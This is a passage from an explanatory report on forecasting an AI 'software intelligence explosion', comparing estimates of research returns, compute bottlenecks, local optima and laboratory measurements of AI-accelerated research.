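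Their second method used OpenAI figures from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because they estimated that it accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending. Combined research effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models' training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes to about 0.96. This is on the other side of the threshold from the first method's estimate, although both methods apply to the same technology.

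Both measures of effort are incomplete. Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that nearly every language model now uses, while company figures miss academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies'. If so, the true r would be higher. For example, if the relevant effort had grown half as fast as the companies', r would be about 1.9.

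A larger correction goes the other way. In a software-only takeoff, the number of AI researchers grows but the computing power for their experiments doesn't. If research depends on labour and computing power in the proportions above, ten times as many AI researchers produce only about 2.2 times as much research. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides the effective r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. With an original r of 0.96, a λ of 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the doubling time after ten doublings would be about seven months without the correction and about six years with it.

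The size of this correction is uncertain. The correction assumes that computing and labour can replace each other to some extent. If they can't, a fixed supply of computing eventually stops any acceleration, whatever r is. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, and that very capable AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. It is hard to tell from the historical record who is right, because computing power and software improved together over the whole period.

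### Progress compared with which older model?

The output side of the calculation uses an estimate of how many times more efficient language models have become. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) show that this number depends on which older model serves as the reference and how much computing power both models get.

The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before it. They trained both at a series of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned each family's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. They then measured how much computing each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part no model could remove.

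At an adjusted loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. At 2.5, a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grows because each further improvement multiplies the computing required by more for an LSTM than for a transformer. If an improvement takes ten times as much computing for a transformer but 20 times as much for an LSTM, the transformer's advantage doubles with each such improvement, even if nobody has a new idea.

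Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a modest benefit that was about the same at every scale. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain in small models. This is less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the gains measured for each change separately, because the benefits of some changes overlap.

These results show that the measured growth rate of efficiency depends on the choice of reference model. For example, a company might train a new transformer every year with much more computing but the same design, a "mixture of experts" in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. Its models would become 63 percent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but would stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which would mean no progress. Someone who used the LSTM as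 the reference would credit the company's researchers with rapid progress when only the size of its training runs had changed.

The same problem affects estimates of the total gain over a decade. Anson Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 14 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 12 doublings, at the scale of notable models in 2023. For very small training runs, they put the gain at perhaps 20-fold, or about four doublings. The research effort was the same in all three cases, so simply dividing growth rates would give an r for small models less than a third of the value implied by the first estimate.

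Research can still have high returns at large scale. A laboratory with the computing power of 2023 that still used LSTMs would gain several hundredfold by inventing the transformer, even with no new chips. But it could make that switch only once. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gains they could account for, measured in doublings, to this switch. An average growth rate that includes the switch is a poor guide to how fast a lineage will improve after making it, and a worse guide to whether another such switch exists.

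A design that outperforms the current one only at large scale is also easy to miss. It may even do worse in small tests, and a laboratory that relied on those tests would reject it. The current design would then be a local optimum for that laboratory, though not for one that could run larger tests.

The large-scale figures are extrapolated from small models, so a small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with compute would change them a lot. The comparison between 7.9-fold and 29-fold is more reliable because it is much closer to the experiments.

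### From apes to humans

Human evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level general intelligence, so writers on takeoff have long used it as a reference. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano draw different conclusions from it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats hominid evolution as evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. Natural selection is blind and slow, and it didn't become much better at designing as hominid brains grew. Yet it kept finding large improvements without needing vastly more time for each one. An AI that worked on its own design would also become a better designer with each improvement, so Yudkowsky expects that a single system could improve very quickly.

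Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, puts more weight on culture. On his account, people pulled ahead of other animals because they could share and accumulate innovations. His reference is the whole human economy, which he estimates doubled about every quarter of a million years when people were hunters, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years under industry. After another such change, the economy might double within weeks. He expects such rapid growth to spread across many firms and machines that trade with each other, without one system leaving the rest behind.

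Christiano argues in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees were under little evolutionary pressure to make technology or do science, so it isn't surprising that fairly small changes could make a similar animal far better at both. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to build useful abilities. They would probably find those small changes early, and AI would become useful gradually, through a series of weaker but still valuable systems.

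All three accept that humans became far more capable than other apes in a short time, but they disagree about what changed. If it was the design of the brain, the right reference for AI is a single improving mind. If it was the sharing of knowledge, the right reference is a society. If it was what evolution selected for, the ape lineage is a poor reference for any technology that people deliberately develop to be useful. So far, the gradual improvement of language models fits Christiano's view best, but people have directed most of that progress, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when AI directs it.

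The value of r for this lineage depends heavily on when the effort is assumed to have begun. This calculation assumes that natural selection works at a constant rate and that brain volume measures its success. Brains in the human line grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres 3.5 million years ago to about 1,350 today, which is 1.6 doublings. If the effort began when the human and chimpanzee lines separated, about seven million years ago, cumulative effort doubled over those 3.5 million years, and r is 1.6. If it began with the first vertebrate brains, about 500 million years ago, cumulative effort grew by less than 1 percent over the same period, and r is above 150.

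Neither figure should go into a takeoff model. Brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence, and a bigger brain is more like additional hardware than better software, which also weakens the case as a basis for predicting a takeoff on fixed hardware. The calculation does show that the starting point of a reference lineage needs to be justified, as well as the choice of species or technology.

The choice of species matters just as much. Chimpanzees have evolved for the same seven million years since their last common ancestor with humans, but their brains are only about 400 cubic centimetres. An r based on their lineage would be close to zero. People naturally study their own lineage, which is also the only one whose members could have asked the question.

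### The lines that dropped out

Researchers usually abandon a technology when it stops improving, so the technologies with long records are mostly those that kept improving. A forecaster who looks for a technology with decades of good data will tend to find one of the successes.

Selection can exaggerate returns even if no approach is better than another. Suppose researchers start with eight equally promising approaches. Each year, each approach has an even chance of doubling in efficiency or not improving, and researchers drop any that fails to double. After three years, one approach remains on average, and it has doubled three times. Extrapolating from its record would predict one doubling a year, but its expected rate is one every two years.

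If the surviving approach really is better, its record is a fair guide to its own future for a while. It is still a poor guide to the next approach, which may fail to improve. Eth and Davidson cite a study of how efficiently many classes of algorithm, including ones outside AI, handle very large problems. Close to half of the classes had basically not improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year.

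Eth and Davidson also roughly estimate r from the same study. The median class improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4. The same calculation gives zero for a class that never improved. They warn against relying on their estimate because they consider its assumptions questionable.

Abandoned lines also affect the measurement of effort. If failed approaches take a constant share of research effort, leaving them out doesn't change r, because total effort and recorded effort grow at the same rate. But if their share is growing, total effort grows faster than recorded effort, and the true r is lower than the estimate. This could easily happen as good ideas become harder to find.

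Gaps in the data can also exclude the histories in which people switched approaches. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose study supplied the figures for the American economy, wanted to include the falling price of light. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they say they gave up because so many different inventions had lowered the price, including electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, that they couldn't add up the relevant research. Matching data is easier to collect for a technology that stays on one path, so the available estimates may be weak evidence of how often people escape from an exhausted approach. This doesn't obviously make r too high, since Bloom and colleagues chose their cases for the quality of the data, not for how well the technology had done.

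Stockfish's developers did adopt an outside idea. In 2020, they added a small neural network to judge positions, and the engine's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues deliberately included the jump when they tested how well their model predicted later data. Without it, the model would have assigned almost no probability to a jump of that size. A reasonable forecast based on the earlier years would have missed the largest improvement in the record.

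The transformer's lead over the LSTM may also be partly due to selection. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap.

Even within one field, researchers may work harder on a problem when it looks promising, so it is hard to tell whether effort caused progress or the prospect of progress attracted effort. Erdil and colleagues mention this issue for chess but found no good way to correct for it, and note that the bias could go in either direction.

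### The scale of measurement

After choosing a lineage, a forecaster still has to decide what to measure. The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as the chess example in the first section showed.

The choice of output measure affects r. For chess, Erdil and colleagues used a conversion in which efficiency doubles with every 99 Elo points. The odds of winning double with every 120 points, so measuring progress by the odds lowers the estimate of r from 0.83 to about 0.68. More generally, if one measure is the square of another, its r is twice as large. An r above 1 predicts acceleration only if the output measure counts research labour, because the growth equation assumes that doubling output doubles the number of AI workers.

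Two of the estimates in the table don't fit this requirement well. The computer vision estimate measures the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures the experience a system needs to learn a task. More efficient training can lead to more or better AI workers, but it isn't the same as running twice as many on the same chips.

Forethought shows that some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. If a measure reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, even if one curve looks much steeper than the other before then.

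For other pairs of measures, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. An agent that makes a mistake once every 100 hours on average has about a 99 percent chance of getting through any given hour without one. If it improves to one mistake every 1,000 hours, the average time between mistakes grows tenfold, but its chance of getting through an hour without one rises only to about 99.9 percent. If it stops making mistakes altogether, the time between mistakes becomes infinite, while the hourly success rate reaches 100 percent.

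METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. Forethought points out that the horizon could become infinite while general ability stayed finite. A system with an infinite horizon could reliably do tasks of the kind tested, however long. But it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder tasks with less compute. A lineage could therefore show runaway growth on this measure while making little progress on others.

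Effective compute has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at other tasks, so a takeoff in efficiency could end with some abilities still below human level.

### Reporting a range

A takeoff forecast should therefore show results for several reference lineages separately instead of averaging them first. The average of 0.8 and 1.4 is 1.1, which gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months after ten doublings under the assumptions at the start of this section. The separate lineages give 14 months and 2.2 months. Averaging produces a confident forecast of mild acceleration, even though one lineage implies that progress slows down and the other that it speeds up.

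Changing one choice at a time also helps. The method of calculation changed r by a factor of about three for chess, and the assumption about fixed computing changed it by about as much for language models. A modeller who tests only different values of λ could miss both effects and report a narrow range. The modeller's report should give the measures of output and effort alongside r, since r for training efficiency and r for chess strength estimate different quantities.

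A modeller can then combine the uncertainties by simulation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* runs its model many times, each time drawing a random value for each parameter from a set range. The draws are log-uniform, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. This is much more informative than a single curve, but someone still has to judge which histories are relevant to set the ends of each range, so a reader also needs to see the result with different ranges.

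The range should also include lineages that stop improving. The growth equation can't represent them, so using it alone amounts to assuming that the chance of a dead end is zero. Nobody knows the actual chance for AI, but if it were 10 percent in each generation, only about 35 percent of lineages would get through ten generations.

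## What do current takeoff estimates rest on?

Every takeoff model has to make assumptions about a stage no laboratory has reached, in which AI systems do nearly all the research. Researchers can estimate a growth rate from past data, but they can't tell from those data whether it would last once people stopped supplying most of the ideas. The main models also track a single rising quantity instead of separate designs, so they can represent a local optimum only indirectly, as a ceiling, falling returns or a long delay.

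### Software on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson's case for a software-only intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 when AI takes over the research.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates how much progress AI-run software research would make in a year. The simulation has three inputs: r, with a median of 1.2; the initial speed-up in software progress once AI can do all the research, with a median of 8 times; and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. It gives slightly better than even odds that three years of AI progress happen within one year, and roughly a 20 percent chance that more than ten do. If r is close to 1, the initial speed-up can decide the outcome, because a loop that starts very fast can complete three years of progress before a slowdown matters, even if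 r is a little too low for lasting acceleration.

A local optimum would appear in this model as falling returns. The simulation starts lowering r immediately, and r approaches zero as software nears its ceiling. The decline is slow, so it has little effect on the chance of three years of progress in one year. To estimate the ceiling, Forethought interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the answers. It calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows. Some readers wanted a wider range because the ceiling might be much higher. Local optima are a reason to extend the range downwards too, because the interviews were about the best possible software, and a particular lineage may stop improving far short of that.

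### Milestones instead of a growth equation

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, divides takeoff into milestones, from a "superhuman coder" to wildly superhuman capabilities. The forecasters estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then adjust for how much AI speeds up the research.

Suppose, for illustration, that people alone would need 20 years to cross a gap. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it takes two years. If the speed-up grows exponentially from 10 to 50 along the way, it takes about one year. If people would instead need 200 years because the next milestone requires an entirely new approach, the same growing speed-up gives about ten years. A local optimum therefore appears in this method as a delay. The method can't represent a gap that a lineage never crosses unless the forecaster allows for an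 infinite crossing time.

The estimate of human research time may also assume a wider range of approaches than an automated laboratory would try. Over 200 years, human researchers would presumably try many approaches and abandon the ones that failed. Dividing their time by a speed-up assumes that AI systems would explore just as widely.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later built a model that separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. Compute limits the gains from better coding sooner than the gains from better taste. If a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a month and its programmers already keep them busy, more programmers add nothing, but an AI that chooses experiments twice as informative could still double the pace of research. Taste also affects whether a lineage gets stuck, because a laboratory with poor taste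 may never test the unfamiliar design that leads further. The project keeps revising its forecasts, and Kokotajlo (2026) notes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the revisions can go in either direction.

Another model, *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process*, predicts that its most important parameter will fall as software approaches the theoretical limit of the hardware. If current software is far from that limit, the parameter could stay high for some time. Nobody can measure the parameter yet, and no historical case matches it. According to the same analysis, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu disagree with the AI Futures Project most about this parameter, so much of the difference between their forecasts comes from intuition.

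### When AI pays for more chips

Real AI companies can expand their hardware. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If better AI earns more money, companies can spend some of it on chips for the next round of improvement.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one between fields of research. Together, the loops can accelerate growth even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose that doubling the quality of either software or hardware makes research in that field 1.5 times as fast and research in the other 1.4 times as fast. Doubling software alone isn't enough for acceleration, because software then has to improve twice as fast just to keep the same percentage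 growth rate. But if both double, research in each field runs about 2.1 times as fast, and growth accelerates.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. A lineage of AI systems stuck at a local optimum would matter most for this condition, because a system that can't learn the remaining tasks won't automate them, however much money it earns.

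Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of AI and the whole economy, has a similar cycle. Investment raises effective compute, effective compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The user sets how much effective compute is needed to automate all tasks. The user could therefore represent a design that needs more compute than the best one by raising this requirement, but the model cannot represent a design that could never do some tasks.

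Growing investment can also hide a local optimum. If software stops improving but companies triple their computing power every year, overall capability keeps rising, and the stall becomes visible only when spending slows. A lineage that gets stuck may benefit from improvements made elsewhere. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that organisations share can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

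### Can more AI researchers replace experiments?

The software-only forecasts depend heavily on whether a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can make good use of millions of AI researchers, or whether they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Economists describe this with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. At a σ of 0 the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so adding drivers without taxis achieves nothing. The usual formula for combining the inputs is

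pace of progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here α is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and compute limits the pace, however much labour is added. The table assumes equal weights and fixed compute, with today's pace set to 1.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
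| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that AI research probably has a ρ between −0.2 and 0, higher than most economic estimates, which run from −1.2 to −0.15. It concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, where the pace is similar whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. With 1,000 times the labour, though, the pace at a ρ of −0.2 is about a third of the pace at 0, a large difference for a forecast in months.

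Forethought's range is higher partly because most economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the manufacturing data clearly leave out worker quality.

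Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but a sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that the number of these that can be run stays the same because the largest models also grow. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against a strict limit on progress from the number of large experiments, but it gives less support to a takeoff on fixed hardware, because the largest training runs were growing throughout those years and some of the measured progress came from that growth.

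The formula itself also has a problem, since compute and labour can have equal weight at only one moment. One reader, commenting on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines today's AI companies with only an abacus to compute on. The formula would then imply that modern chips could make progress only a few times faster. The reader adds that compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by three or four. A formula that economists fitted to factories may not work over such a wide range in either direction.

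Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used much more compute per employee. In the first version of the analysis, the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, compute and researchers replace each other easily, and a company would use six times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

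In the second version, the input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all. The two estimates differ because ordinary compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on both, and spending a larger share on something as its price rises suggests that it has no good replacement.

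Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same for every company and year, but it would matter if it changed over time. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate were correct.

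The condition for an explosion depends on the value of σ. In the growth equation, λ adjusts for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ > β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of research reduces the effect of AI labour. With a labour share of one third, r has to be above 3. This is the correction behind the finding in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute bottlenecks reduce effective returns by a factor of three.
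- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

These conditions concern endless acceleration. A σ just below 1 rules that out but still allows the pace to increase temporarily by thirtyfold or more. Forethought defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks.

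AI researchers might have to wait for earlier steps of their research to finish, as well as for compute. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* considers these limits on doing research in parallel. If a tenth of the work on a project consists of steps that each depend on the last, extra researchers can make the project at most ten times as fast. Researchers who think faster could exceed that limit, but only until they have to wait for an experiment.

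### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study takeoff by measuring the current feedback loop. They avoid the term RSI in their technical work because its meaning varies. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the researchers, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others for fully autonomous growth, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for growth faster than exponential. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, which they call **self-sustaining acceleration**.

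Its condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Current takeoff estimates rest on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so their estimate is about 1.

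These estimates measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a threefold increase in effective compute adds about 7 points. Research effort currently has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at the same rate, and new staff and chips supply most of that growth. If the number of staff and chips stopped growing, AI would have to supply the growth instead. A year of algorithmic progress adds about 7 points, so the threshold is a roughly 15 percent increase in research effort per point.

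The paper compares this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI contributes now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, AI did not clearly benefit engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

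This suggests that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, but the margin depends on uncertain inputs. The paper lists estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The next table shows the result of substituting each estimate into the same condition, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
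|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (entire process) | 13% |
| 10-fold (entire process, highest estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough, but 9 percent is itself probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour is a third of the effort, making it four times as productive multiplies the total by only 1.6, or about 3 percent a point. The average could also be too low for the newest models. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added 19 percent, which is above the paper's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the contribution per point to be rising, for the same reason that GPT-5 helped researchers more than GPT-2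 did.

METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says the evidence can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is still useful because it identifies the measurement that matters most, which is how much research effort rises with each step in capability. A study could estimate this by giving some researchers an older model and others a newer one.

### Acceleration that runs out

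Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could sustain itself for a while and then stop. These episodes, which they call "growth spurts", are the closest any of these models comes to a local optimum.

A spurt can occur when AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold improvement reduces it to 50.5, but no improvement to the second stage can bring the total below 50. The AI is then almost at a local optimum, because no change it can make helps much, but a person who could improve the first stage would restart progress.

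A low ceiling has the same effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. Such improvements are easy to test, so AI systems are likely to make them early. A forecaster who extrapolated from them could mistake a short spurt for the start of a takeoff. New architectures may have much more room for improvement, but they are expensive to test.

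The loop may also fail to improve the capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. The paper calls these broad capabilities and separates them from narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so a lineage could become far better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems while making little progress on work that is hard to check. Narrow progress could still spill over into broad capabilities, since a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns efficiently from new experience.

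Another limit depends on the size of training runs. The paper's appendix uses an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

With a T of 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400, because some of the unused quality becomes useful. Under this formula, a lineage on fixed hardware would level off for lack of compute even if its researchers kept finding better algorithms, and a new design at the same scale couldn't end the plateau.

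The appendix also suggests path dependence as another explanation for why past algorithms have worked best at large scale. Researchers knew that computing power would keep growing, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that would do well without that growth. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might find good algorithms for a fixed scale. Historical data can't separate the two explanations, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough.

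### What laboratories have measured

The strongest evidence for a working self-improvement loop comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that until 2025 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors, and that its agents now write and edit entire files. Engineers there merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

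Code is only one part of research. If writing code took a third of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.4 times as fast. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Both figures are self-reports, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. A METR experiment in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

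AI has also improved at choosing what to do next. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This is more relevant to local optima than the amount of code, because a system needs good judgement to recognise a promising design that doesn't yet score well. But the comparison only covers decisions within Anthropic's existing research programme, so it doesn't test whether Claude would notice that the programme itself was on the wrong track. On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

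Spending on agents has risen even faster than these measures of productivity. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. It rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

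These figures show that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but they measure an input to research. Under the condition above, faster growth in research effort lowers the return to research unless algorithms also improve faster. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their calibration because they didn't know what share of spending it represented, and they assumed the share was still low, which may no longer be true.

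METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do on their own. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the leading model's 50 percent horizon was 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. From 2023 to 2026, the horizon doubled roughly every five months.

The trend combines models from more than one lineage. The models up to 2025 came from OpenAI and the last came from Anthropic, so the trend can keep rising even if many individual lineages get stuck.

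The horizon also depends on the kind of task and the required reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, by March 2026, public models with a good scaffold had a horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check. It also estimates that the horizon at 90 percent reliability is much shorter. This fits the idea of a narrow acceleration, since a loop of easily checked tasks could already run for a long time unaided, but one that depends on judging new research directions could not.

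### What would have to be true for the sceptics to be right?

Thorstad's objection to the singularity hypothesis starts from cases where exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. The same pattern appears in the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Linear gains are still compatible with takeoff if each point raises research effort by a large enough percentage, so Thorstad's argument also needs the claim that the gains help research too little. The estimate that each point raises research effort by 9 percent supports him for now, but it doesn't show that the percentage will stay low.

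Another objection is that AI agents quickly use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that many people have seen this when agents optimise algorithms on their own. This would limit takeoff only if a stronger model couldn't find more improvements after the agents had stopped finding them.

Data could also be a bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining data may be a one-time gain, since a developer can remove the bad text only once. Data for later training stages may be easier to expand, particularly if AI systems learn to build good practice environments for their successors. A software-only takeoff model that counts both kinds of improvement as ordinary algorithmic progress would extrapolate the one-time gain into the future.

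Politics could also slow takeoff, even if the technical loop were strong enough. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would matter least for a takeoff on existing chips and most in models where takeoff depends on ever larger investment.

Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding tournament record) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people.

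Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration. A system that can build its successor has automated the research, but the successor might be only slightly better, and the one after that no better. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration and the ability to automate research as separate conditions. Full automation could even make a local optimum harder to leave, if the people who used to suggest a different approach no longer do the research.
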